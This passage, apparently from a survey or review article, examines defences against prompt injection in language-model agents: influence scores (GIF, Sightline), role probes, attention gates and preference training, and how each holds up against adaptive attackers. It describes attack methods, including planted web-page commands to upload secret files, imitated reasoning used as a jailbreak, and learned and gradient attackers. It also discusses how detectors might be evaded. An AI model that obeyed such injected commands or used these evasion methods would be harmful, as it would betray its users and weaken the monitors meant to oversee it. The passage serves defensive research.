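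These numbers correctly identify what drove the decision, but a high score doesn't prove an attack, because the facts in an honest CV should also strongly influence a hiring recommendation. Štorek and colleagues therefore pass the most influential passages to another language model, which decides whether their influence was legitimate.

### GIF on agent benchmarks

Štorek and colleagues recorded agents built on six open models as they ran on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, and on AgentDAM, which tests whether browser agents leak private data. They ranked the input tokens by their influence on each action and counted how many of the top tokens came from the planted instruction or the private data. An effective method should rank more of these tokens near the top in runs where the agent broke the rules.

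With the top five tokens, GIF's average AUROC on AgentDojo was 75%, compared with 56% for the GIF paper's version of RTBAS's attention-based screener. With the top 50, GIF scored 91% and the screener 84%. On AgentDAM, the scores were 75% and 57%, so GIF was less effective at finding leaks than injections. For one of the six models, the screener did better than GIF on AgentDojo, by 94% to 80%. This test also relied on knowing which tokens belonged to the attack, which a deployed system wouldn't know.

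The more realistic test gave a language model one to three highlighted passages and asked it to judge whether to allow or deny each action. It scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as the same model reading the whole record. On AgentDojo and MSB, showing the judge a single passage cut token use by 63–73%. With three passages, the small Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on both benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost. But the judge still reads the attacker's words, so it could be vulnerable to injection. Štorek and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to fool the judge or lower a GIF score.

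GIF can also work for closed models. Štorek and colleagues used a 0.6-billion-parameter model to compute the scores for a model 200 times its size, and this changed the judge's accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the mathematical guarantee then applies to the small model, not the larger model that acted.

### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

Attention weights look like a measure that takes less computation, since text can influence later positions only through attention. Xu and colleagues prove that when a token changes slightly, a head's output changes by an amount at most proportional to the weight the head gives that token.

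A large weight doesn't establish influence, though. A head can give the page nearly all its weight and still pass on nothing if its value and output matrices turn the page's vectors into zeros. Another head can also cancel what the first one passes on. A tiny weight doesn't rule out influence either, because the page's wording affects how much attention it gets. Xu and colleagues construct a head that gives a token a weight of about $2\times10^{-9}$. If the token were different, the head would give it nearly all the weight and the output would change. This resembles Fenton's program, in which an assignment that doesn't run still conveys information.

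Attention weights between the answer and the page also don't measure the influence the page has on the answer through the user's question. In Qwen3-8B, the direct route accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input.

These problems show up in practice. Xu and colleagues planted distinctive names, numbers and links in prompts and kept the cases where the model copied them word for word. They tested two attention-based methods. Depending on the model, AttnTrace found only 34–76% of these copies and RTBAS's screener only 42–77%. Attackers may still find such gaps hard to exploit deliberately. *AttnTrace* (2025) reports an attack that optimised its planted text to attract less attention while still working, but had difficulty lowering attention enough to escape detection.

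### What the Lean-checked theorem covers

GIF has a stronger mathematical basis than attention scores. Let $I(U;Y)$ be the true information that the next token $Y$ carries about the noise $U$. Štorek and colleagues proved, and checked in Lean, that

$$I(U;Y)\le\mathrm{GIF}(\tau)+o(\tau)\quad\text{as }\tau\to0$$

where $o(\tau)$ is an error that shrinks faster than $\tau$. The theorem covers one prompt, one passage and one output position. It also assumes that the model is smooth near that prompt, so that the Jacobian describes small changes well.

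GIF's theorem compares a page with slightly altered versions of its embeddings, most of which don't correspond to any text, whereas noninterference compares any two pages an attacker might write. So even a score of zero doesn't show that a different page would have left the output unchanged.

Xu and colleagues give an example of the gap. Suppose a model has two possible next tokens, "send" with score $20u$ and "wait" with score 0, where the page supplies $u$. If $u=1$, the model is almost certain to choose "send", so the Fisher matrix is nearly zero, and with $\tau=1$ the GIF score is less than a millionth of a bit. But a page with $u=-1$ would change the choice to "wait". Noise with $\tau=1$ would make $u$ negative about 16% of the time, so the true information is about 0.57 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only as $\tau$ approaches zero.

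Confident outputs like this are common. In the calls Xu and colleagues collected, Qwen3-8B gave the output token more than 99% of the probability in one output out of five. An agent's decision to call a tool may often be this confident.

Even if the scores are accurate, a threshold also lets some influence through. If a developer trusts any output to which the page contributed less than one bit, an attacker still has nearly enough influence to settle a yes-or-no decision. Small amounts also add up, so half a bit at each of 20 steps makes ten bits.

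*AttriGuard* (2026) shows the tradeoff with a different measure, which is whether the agent would still propose a tool call after the software weakens the untrusted text. With GPT-4.1-mini, 12.17% of attacks succeeded under the mildest weakening. At the next level, no attacks succeeded, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 76.5% to 70.6%.

### Sightline's calibrated miss rate

Since neither attention nor sensitivity can prove that an input had no influence, Xu and colleagues settled for a statistical guarantee. Sightline runs the model once over a recorded prompt and answer and measures how much the answer attended to each input in every attention head. From these measurements, a simple classifier predicts whether the answer used the input. It can learn that heavy attention from a particular head suggests the input went unused. Three language models supplied the training labels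 by judging whether each answer reflected each input.

Xu and colleagues next used calls with known labels to set the classifier's threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of true influences on average. They tested the classifier on four models, with prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects that it hadn't seen in training. The ranges below span the four models. The last column gives the share of unnecessary labels that each method removed when set to miss about 1% of true influences.

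| Method | AUROC with two added copies | AUROC on the most confident fifth of outputs | Unnecessary labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | 54–69% | 84–89% | 13–19% |
| GIF, summed over 32 tokens | 63–74% | 63–75% | 1–12% |
| RTBAS's attention-based screener | 84–99% | 83–89% | 15–29% |
| Sightline | 99–100% | 91–96% | 44–66% |

GIF does worse than RTBAS's screener here on confident outputs, whereas Štorek and colleagues mostly found the opposite in agent runs. Each group wrote its own version of the rival method, and the tasks differ. GIF's agent tests measured which tokens mattered most, while Sightline's measured whether an input mattered at all. GIF may therefore be better at finding the source of a suspicious action than at showing that an input had no influence.

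On AgentDojo, with a target of missing at most 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels from a Qwen3-8B agent. A policy that blocked calls with untrusted labels caught all 34 tool calls that carried out an attack. With only 34 calls, that result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

The guarantee requires new calls to resemble the ones used for calibration, and an attacker has reason to make theirs different. Someone who knew the classifier could search for a planted instruction that it marks as unused. Xu and colleagues didn't test such an attack. A system could guard against it by using Sightline only to choose what to hide and then running the model again, as RTBAS does.

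## Whether the model's internal sense of role follows the label

Sightline and GIF estimate whether a passage influenced an output. Researchers have also examined hidden states to find which source the model assigns to a passage. Trained instruction hierarchies depend on the model internally representing a sentence planted on a web page as tool output, so that it only has to learn not to obey such text. Many engineers who would keep labels in outside software expect the model to represent the sentence as the user's own words, in which case the role tag has already failed by the time the model chooses an action.

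### How role probes work

In ordinary chat data, user tags mostly contain questions and requests, and tool tags mostly contain documents and data. A classifier trained on such data could learn to recognise requests and ignore the tags. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) avoided this by putting the same text in every role. For each model, they wrapped 250 passages of web text in each of five kinds of tag: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output.

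They then trained a linear classifier at each layer to recover the role from the hidden state of a single token. They left out the tag tokens themselves, so the classifier had to find the trace that a tag leaves on the ordinary words inside it. For a hidden state $h$, the probe gives role $r$ the probability

$$P(r\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_r\cdot h+b_r)}{\sum_{r'}\exp(w_{r'}\cdot h+b_{r'})}$$

where $w_r$ and $b_r$ are learned. Ye and colleagues call $P(\text{user}\mid h)$ the token's Userness and $P(\text{tool}\mid h)$ its Toolness. The probe learns its directions $w_r$ from tags alone, but anything else that moves $h$ in the same direction will change the score too.

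### Wording outweighs the tag

Ye and colleagues next applied the probes to 200 real conversations, first with the correct tags and then with each whole conversation inside tool tags. The second version resembles an injection because text that reads like a user's request is tagged as tool output. The table gives the average scores for the users' messages, in percent.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
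|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

User text in tool tags kept a Userness of 76% to 88%, only 3 to 12 points lower than with the correct tag. If the tag determined the role, Userness would have been close to zero. The models' own answers were even harder to relabel. The probes still gave them an 85–98% probability of being answers when they were inside tool tags.

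Later layers did not correct this by giving the tag more weight. Userness followed much the same curve through the layers whichever tags the text had. For untagged text, it often fell between the two tagged curves, so Ye and colleagues describe the tag as a weak offset to a dominant effect of style.

For system prompts, position mattered more than style. One test on gpt-oss-20b used conversations with the tags removed, the turns shuffled and a correctly tagged system prompt inserted at token 100. The untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% as system text, while the real system prompt scored about 5%.

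Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that an attacker can reproduce the internal signal of a trusted tag by choosing the right words. Their own conclusion, that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the model's internal representation, goes further than their data. Their probes do recover the tag on neutral web text, though in conversation wording moves the hidden state further along the same directions than the tag does. Information about the tag could also survive in directions that these probes don't use, since the classifiers in the ASIDE experiments recovered it from a model with only role tags.

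### Role confusion and attack success

Ye and colleagues call it role confusion when a model represents untrusted text as a more trusted role. To test whether role confusion predicts which attacks succeed, they had a gpt-oss-20b agent summarise web pages containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command stayed the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates, many of which attributed the command to the user, the assistant or a tool. In 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command's Userness was in the lowest group and 70% when it was in the highest.

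Templates that named the user as the source produced the highest Userness scores. Such a claim might persuade the model in some other way, with Userness merely rising alongside. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a regression with Userness and the claimed source as separate inputs. For a command attributed to the assistant, the estimated chance of success is

$$p=\sigma(-2.16+6.01\,u)$$

where $u$ is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Raising $u$ from 0.2 to 0.5 raises $p$ from 28% to 70%. Attributing the command to the user adds 0.84 inside the brackets, about as much as raising $u$ by 0.14.

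The claimed source therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern. But templates differ in other ways, such as how clearly they separate the command from the page. A template that makes the command stand out could raise both Userness and obedience without one causing the other. The trials also covered only one model, one command and ten pages.

A second experiment changed the style deliberately. In jailbreak tests on six models, harmful requests accompanied by an imitation of the model's private reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. When another model paraphrased the imitation, keeping its argument but removing its style, the success rate fell to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the probability that the probe assigned to "reasoning" fell from 79% to 29%. The change in style clearly caused the drop in success, but it may not have worked by changing the perceived role, because a paraphrase also changes many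 other features of the hidden states.

### Shortcuts learned in training

Security training usually puts attacks only in the untrusted role, so a model can learn to refuse anything that reads like an attack without learning to check its source. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this on GPT-3.5, which they fine-tuned on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' instruction hierarchy. They used a system prompt that instructed the model to refuse certain requests, and added a sentence instructing it to ignore that restriction. They put this sentence either in the user's message or in the system prompt, where a developer is entitled to put it.

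The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. The original model refused 100% and 74% of the time in the same two cases, so training had made the model less sensitive to the source. A benchmark with attacks only in user messages would not have shown this, since both models score almost perfectly on it.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. Each combined a system task with a user message that could be read as data or a request. For instance, the system prompt might ask the model to classify a question, and the user message would be a question the model could answer instead. Training improved resistance to attacks, but when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the outputs barely changed. The model had learned to follow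 certain types of task wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance from 33% to 96% on one set of attempts to extract the system prompt, and from 33% to 72% on a set of hijacking attempts.

The improved model still used another shortcut, treating the text nearest the beginning as the instruction. It had always resisted one simple attack, but it did so less than 50% of the time after the researchers put a little general text, such as a statement that it was an AI assistant, before the real task. The same text did less harm when it came after the task. Inserting blank tokens or changing only the position numbers also weakened the model's resistance, so distance from the start was enough to cause the failure.

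More training data can remove each shortcut once someone finds it, but Wang and colleagues expected others to appear, so they strengthened the label by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. If the last system token has position $k$, the first user token gets $k+1+d$ instead of $k+1$, with $d$ set to 256 or 512. The order within each message stays the same, and nothing the user types can close the gap, so it is a provenance label.

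With the original 2,300 examples, the gap raised Llama's resistance to extraction from 33% to 62%. Resistance to hijacking rose only from 33% to 37%, and resistance to another set of attacks fell from 90% to 85%. Gemma 2 9B improved on two of the four sets and stayed at 99% or 100% on the others. Llama's accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by no more than two points. The method marks a single boundary between a system prompt and a user message, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it on agents that alternate between several sources.

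### Role probes on Heads of Security

Heads of Security uses gates to apply the label directly to attention. Shilov and colleagues trained role probes by the same method on GPT-OSS-20B with and without these gates. On harmless AgentDojo tasks, the probes recognised tool output much better in the gated model, across its layers. On attacked tasks, the injected text had lower Userness in the gated model. The gates changed the model's internal sense of role without altering the text or the model's original weights, so wording doesn't have to dominate that sense.

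Part of the improvement may come from how the probes were trained. For the gated model, tool text was marked as untrusted during probe training, as it would be in deployment. The same passage therefore went through different gates in tool tags than in user tags, and the probe could learn to detect the gates' effects. The two models also had separately trained probes, so the same Userness score may not mean the same thing in both.

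It is also unclear whether the gated model is safer because it recognises roles better. Reduced attention to the page could stop attacks by itself and lower Userness as a side effect. Shilov and colleagues claim only a correlation. Their gated model also reported fewer injections than the original, so recognising text as tool output doesn't ensure that a model will detect an attack in it.

### Readable but unused, active but unreadable

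A model can contain information that it fails to act on. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The probes achieved an AUROC of 93–98% across eight models, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters, on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that they hadn't seen in training. They detected injections almost perfectly even when an automated search had found wordings that the agents obeyed.

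In difficult AgentDojo settings, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 47.2% of the time. Dong and colleagues then had software insert a short piece of reasoning about injections whenever the probe raised an alarm, and the rate fell to 2.9%. The information behind the alarm was already inside the model, but the model didn't reliably act on it without the inserted reasoning.

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) reports that probes could read from an agent's hidden states how its tool calls depended on one another. Copying the relevant states from one run into another shifted the probe's reading, but it did not move the agent's next tool call towards the first run's in either of the two layers tested.

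A linear probe can also miss information that a model can use. Suppose user tokens have the values $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$ in two coordinates, and tool tokens have $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. No straight line separates the two groups, but the product of the coordinates is 1 for every user token and −1 for every tool token, and a later layer could compute that product.

### Matched controls

A probe may also succeed by detecting something irrelevant. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined tests that compare a recorded step of an agent's work with the same step plus an injection. The injection always makes the prompt longer, so a detector given only the change in length would separate the two versions perfectly. For attacks that appear as banners in screenshots, they recommend control images in which the banner has the same position, font and colour but different words.

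Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, used matched controls to compare five internal signals on Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They put 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless documents into the same prompt template. Role probes separated the attacks from the harmless documents with an AUROC of 71% on Qwen and 77% on Gemma. Dong and colleagues' method scored 84% and 68%, well below its results in the original study. The matched template could explain the drop, but so could the different prompts and models. Gupta and Tembey give a similar warning about comparing their role-probe scores with their earlier ones.

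Their results also differed between attacks the model obeyed and attacks that failed. The table gives the AUROC in percent for four of the signals. Every comparison uses the same harmless documents.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | 82.2 | 63.1 | 80.2 | 75.7 |
| Attention Tracker | 94.9 | 69.1 | 88.7 | 63.6 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 87.3 | 81.2 | 85.5 | 61.5 |
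| PIShield | 63.7 | 89.8 | 82.1 | 98.0 |

PIShield, a probe trained to detect that a prompt contains an injection, did best on the attacks that failed. A blatant injection is probably easy for the probe to detect and for the model to reject. A high detection score therefore doesn't mean that the attack will work.

The role probe did better on successful attacks, which fits Ye and colleagues' account. But Gupta and Tembey measured how much untrusted text in a user message resembled a system prompt, not how much tool output resembled a user. They also replaced some failed attacks with successful variants that presented the planted instruction as authoritative. These variants made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, and their wording may itself have raised the role score. On both models, Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention has moved from the user's task to the untrusted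 text, separated successful attacks better than the role probe did.

### Editing the role inside the model

To test whether role confusion causes attacks to succeed, researchers need to change the internal role without changing the text. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) have come closest, in *Readable Before Actionable*. They compared messages that asked a model to carry out a command with messages that asked it to summarise a note containing the same command. Probes distinguished the two with an AUROC of 92%, even after the researchers reversed the link between role and quotation marks found in the training data. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation scored 51%.

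They then calculated a direction $d$, of length 1, from the average "data" state to the average "instruction" state. Taking a state $h$ from one run and $h^D$ from another, they replaced only the part of $h$ that lies along $d$:

$$h'=h+d\,d^{\top}(h^D-h)$$

In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen2.5 7B, replacing only the part along $d$ switched the model's choice between a weather tool and a calculator in 82–98% of cases. Replacing everything except that part switched it in 4–7%. In layers 8 to 16, the edit along $d$ never switched the choice, although probes could already detect the role before the later layers.

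This result is strange evidence about role, because both runs contained a direct request from the user, one about the weather and the other about a sum. A direction that represented only role should have had about the same value in both runs, so copying that value from one to the other should have done little. By the later layers, $d$ probably also carries information about what the model is about to do. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't isolate role. They also swapped complete hidden states between AgentDojo runs, which made the model follow the attack in 65.4% of the runs where it had resisted, but a complete state contains much more than the role.

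Even an edit that changes a model's output may not have changed its sense of role. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes edits that change the information a model works from and edits that only push it towards a certain output. Its test changes an internal value with known consequences and checks whether the model's next steps follow from the new value. Applied to role, the test would expect a model that treated a planted sentence as the user's to follow a harmless request in that sentence as well as a harmful one, and to name the user if asked who wrote it. An edit that only pushed the model towards sending an email would produce neither result.

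In ASIDE, Zverev and colleagues gave instruction embeddings to planted text, and the model obeyed it more. This change altered everything computed from those embeddings, so the result doesn't show that the role signal was responsible.

A decisive experiment would take planted sentences that an ordinary model usually obeys and leave their words and tags unchanged. It would change only the component that Ye and colleagues' probes read, switching it from user to tool at the positions of those sentences, in the layers before the model settles on an action. It would make the opposite change to sentences that the model usually ignores. As controls, it would make edits of the same size in random directions and in the direction that signals an attack. Some of the planted requests should be harmless, so that the model's recognition of danger couldn't explain the result.

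If obedience fell sharply after the first change and rose after the second, role confusion would be a cause of prompt injection, and better internal labels would address it. If obedience barely changed, Userness would be a by-product, and a defence could improve its probe scores without making the agent safer. The same edit could test Heads of Security by restoring the injected text's original Userness while leaving the gates on. If the attacks still failed, the gates would be working by reducing attention rather than by improving the model's recognition of roles.

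## Whether built-in labels hold against adaptive attacks, and what they cost in use

A label inside the model can improve probe scores and benchmark results yet still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Many of the tests described so far used a fixed list of injections that people wrote without the defence in mind. Role tags with training have since performed much worse under adaptive attacks, and attention gates have had mixed results.

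### Why fixed tests mislead

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, runs them against the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better texts. Gradient attacks need access to the model's weights. A search attack needs only the target's replies, and uses a language model to rewrite the most promising texts. A reinforcement-learning attack also trains that language model, so its proposals improve over time. People can run the loop too. More than 500 took part in a competition that Nasr and colleagues held. Together they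 broke every scenario in a selected set, while the search attack broke 69% of them.

Two of the 12 defences, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, use role tags with training. A reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, mostly by imitating system messages in ordinary words, as Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion would predict. Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign that Meta released as a trained model, has a separate role tag for untrusted data. Fixed AgentDojo attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. None of the 12 defences writes a label into token vectors or attention weights, so these results are a reason to distrust fixed tests of designs that do, but they are not evidence that those designs fail.

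An attack success rate also means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 800 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts aren't independent. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every scenario had carried the same 17.8% risk per attempt, attacks would have succeeded in nearly all of them within 30 attempts. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail all 200 times in others.

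### Meta-SecAlign in other hands

Adaptive attacks on versions of Meta-SecAlign have succeeded from 5% to 100% of the time, and much of the difference comes from the attacker. At the low end, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded an average of 5% of the time against a defended Llama model and 12.5% against a smaller defended Qwen model. But these attacks were weak, succeeding only about 14% and 32% of the time against the undefended models.

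*PISmith* (2026) compares weak and strong attackers on one model, the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign. With one attempt, three search methods succeeded 11% to 21% of the time on average, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 87% of the time. With ten attempts, the trained attacker essentially always succeeded. Its training used only 100 examples from one dataset, yet it worked on 12 others. One explanation, from *Learning to Inject* (2026), is that a learned attacker produces texts unlike those in any fixed set of training attacks.

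White-box attackers did at least as well. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new optimisation methods on other models. The best one made the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign print the attacker's chosen word in every test, while the strongest existing method, after tuning, succeeded in 82% of tests.

Even fixed attacks can work when the data is unfamiliar. *LocalAlign* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on a Llama version of Meta-SecAlign succeeded 45% of the time on Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, but never on SEP.

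### Learned attackers against attention gates

Shilov and colleagues made the fullest comparison of a built-in label with SecAlign in October 2026, when they tested their own method, Heads of Security. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model, defended or undefended. Each attacker was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 310 malicious goals for 1,240 steps of 80 attempts each, or about 99,000 attempts in all.

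The test used 100 new goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool results. An attack counted as successful if the agent's next tool call named the attacker's tool. Shilov and colleagues also tried each attacker on the models it hadn't trained against. The table gives the strongest attacker's success rate in each case, in percent.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
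| Llama-3.3-70B | 99 | 82 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning effort | 97 | 85 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 100 | 82 | 36 |

The gates and SecAlign were trained on the same kind of preference data, so the large gap between them is good evidence that the form of the label matters. But the lowest attack success rates against the gates may also reflect how these attackers learn, since reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. The attacker trained against the gated Llama never succeeded during training. On GPT-OSS at medium effort, 3.2% of training attempts against the gates succeeded. The resulting attacker then succeeded against the gates 3% of the time, compared with 10% for an attacker trained against SecAlign.

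When GPT-OSS reasoned less, 40% of the training attempts succeeded, and that attacker then beat the gates on 36% of the new goals. So an attacker who found a way past the early failures might do much better than 1% or 10%. Shilov and colleagues gave every attacker an easier second model to practise on to help with this, but it wasn't enough.

The results also depend on luck in training the attacker. Two attackers trained against Meta-SecAlign succeeded in 54% and 87% of their training attempts. Shilov and colleagues report standard errors of at most 1.4 points for these attacks, but these come from repeated tests on the same goals and don't include the variation between trained attackers.

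### Attackers with the weights

For the white-box test, Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, develop 50 versions of an attack from *Claudini* to target the gated GPT-OSS-20B. They chose one that succeeded in three of six development cases. It optimises 120 tokens added to the injection, using up to $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per case.

On 100 AgentDojo cases, the attack took about $6\times10^{16}$ operations to reach a 50% success rate with the gates, and about $2.2\times10^{16}$ with SecAlign or no defence. On InjecAgent, it took $3\times10^{16}$ with the gates and about $0.9\times10^{16}$ with SecAlign or no defence. Using the whole budget, it succeeded on 90% of the InjecAgent cases with the gates, 100% with SecAlign and 95% with no defence.

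The attack needs three times the computation, but the total is still small. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak, so it could use the entire compute budget for one case in under two minutes at that rate, or perhaps several times that in practice. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary chips can break it in a day. By that standard, the gates slow a white-box attack but don't prevent it.

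Before GPT-5.6-Sol adapted it, the attack broke only 2% of the InjecAgent cases with gates, which on its own would have suggested that the gates were nearly immune. The published gradient attacks on AIR and Provenance-Aware Transformers mostly used general methods that were less thoroughly adapted to the defence, so we should be cautious about their low success rates too.

Shilov and colleagues could run only 20 cases on the larger Llama model, though they allowed 50 times as much computation for each. The attack succeeded in 12 cases without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with gates. The one-case difference between SecAlign and gates is too small to rank them.

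### Losses on ordinary questions

SecAlign and ASIDE reduce performance only slightly on the simple questions that most papers use to measure utility. Shilov and colleagues found larger losses when they put a few worked examples before the question, a common technique called few-shot prompting, and marked the whole prompt as trusted. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

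| Test | Model | No defence | SecAlign | ASIDE | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, five examples | GPT-OSS-20B | 68.3 | 59.4 | 52.1 | 67.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, five examples | Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3 | 16.1 | not tested | 54.8 |
| GSM8K, one example | GPT-OSS-20B | 93.6 | 70.9 | 93.2 | 92.3 |
| GSM8K, one example | Llama-3.3-70B | 93.7 | 2.0 | not tested | 93.2 |

Meta-SecAlign often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question. On MMLU, an easier version of MMLU-Pro, it scored 28.4% with all five examples in one message but 81.7% with each example in its own conversation turn, so it still had the knowledge to answer.

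Meta-SecAlign had similar trouble in longer conversations. In a test with three unrelated requests, one of them with untrusted data attached, the undefended Llama and the gated one completed nearly all the requests. When the data came with the second request, Meta-SecAlign completed that request only 43% of the time. In one conversation, it answered a question about Thai food, and the user then asked how to prepare the dish named in the attached data, which was chocolate chip cookies. Meta-SecAlign wrote a recipe for pad thai instead, and returned to that recipe when the user asked about something else.

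These mistakes look like the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found, in which a model treats the text nearest the beginning as the instruction. That shortcut works on SecAlign's training data, which consists of single exchanges. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the gates avoided the shortcut because training could change only 46,080 numbers in the Llama model, too few to learn much about the format of the data. They also expect more varied training data to reduce SecAlign's losses, so the losses may not be an unavoidable effect of role tags.

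### Losses when agents use tools

ASIDE did far worse as an agent. Shilov and colleagues adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B, and the best of several versions completed nine of 95 harmless AgentDojo tasks, while the undefended model completed about two-thirds. On 79 of the tasks, the ASIDE version never obtained a tool result. In one case it wrote that it was fetching the user's to-do list and then stopped.

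Three of the researchers behind Heads of Security had also worked on ASIDE, so its adaptation of the method is stronger evidence against it than a rival's would usually be. In a control, a small adapter trained on the same data with the rotation switched off kept AgentDojo utility at 64%, while the same adapter with rotation fell to 8%, so the training data alone didn't destroy tool use. Rotated text in the prompt can't explain most of the failures either, because only external text was rotated and in those cases the agent failed before any arrived. Training with the rotation must have changed how the model handles ordinary trusted prompts. It is unclear whether training on examples of tool use would fix this.

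The gates also lowered the model's utility on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in which the data an agent reads should often change what it does next. Llama-3.3-70B completed 18.3% of the harmless tasks with the gates and 33.7% undefended, while Meta-SecAlign completed 41.7%. There are only 60 such tasks, but the drop was almost as large across the 560 combinations of task and attack, where utility fell from 30.9% to 18.4%. On AgentDojo, the gates raised the model's utility slightly, from 53.7% to 58.5%.

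A likely reason is that the gates reduce attention to tool results in the heads that help choose the next action, which hurts an agent that must read a page to learn what to do.

When Shilov and colleagues trained the gates in GPT-OSS-20B at a lower learning rate, which makes smaller changes, the model was more useful but less secure. The table compares results, in percent, for the gentlest and strongest settings they tried. WASP tests agents that browse the web.

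| Gates on GPT-OSS-20B | AgentDyn utility | WASP utility | Fixed attacks on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 56.2 | 38.2 |
| Gentlest | 55.0 | 57.3 | 8.9 |
| Strongest | 41.7 | 41.6 | 0.9 |

The 10% figure against learned attackers comes from the strongest setting, which also lowers scores on both of these benchmarks by about 15 points.

On a collection of emails containing injections, Meta-SecAlign let 12.7% of attacks through, compared with 2.1% for the undefended Llama and none with gates. The user had asked only for a summary, but Meta-SecAlign called a tool in 30% of its replies, sometimes with an address the attacker had supplied.

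### Better training with ordinary role tags

In *SecPO*, another paper from October 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues kept Meta-SecAlign's role tags and changed how the model trains. Their result suggests that the label may not require a change to the architecture.

They began with the loss. SecAlign's DPO loss compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen copy, $\pi_0$, on the same attacked prompt $x$. But the frozen copy is vulnerable, so the comparison holds the trained model close to bad behaviour. SecPO gives the frozen copy the prompt with the injection removed:

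$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}$$

As before, $y_w$ answers the user and $y_l$ follows the injection. Suppose the frozen copy makes $y_l$ 100 times as likely as $y_w$ under attack, but $y_w$ 100 times as likely as $y_l$ on the clean prompt, and that training has made the two answers equally likely under attack. With DPO, $\Delta$ is then $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, and the training pressure is already fading. With SecPO, $\Delta$ is about −4.6, and the pressure stays strong until $y_w$ is 100 times as likely as $y_l$ under attack, the same ratio the frozen copy gives on the clean prompt.

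Chen and colleagues also replaced the fixed training attacks with adaptive ones. For each example, another language model tried up to 240 injections against the current state of the model, and the most effective one went into training. Nasr and colleagues had pointed out that, in image recognition, only this kind of adversarial training gave meaningful robustness. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips. Chen and colleagues then reused the resulting attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

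The table gives attack success rates in percent, using kinds of attack that weren't part of the training.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign's method | SecPO with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on SEP, search, 800 attempts | 100 | 89.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on SEP, learned attacker, 10 attempts | 98.7 | 95.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo, search, 800 attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |

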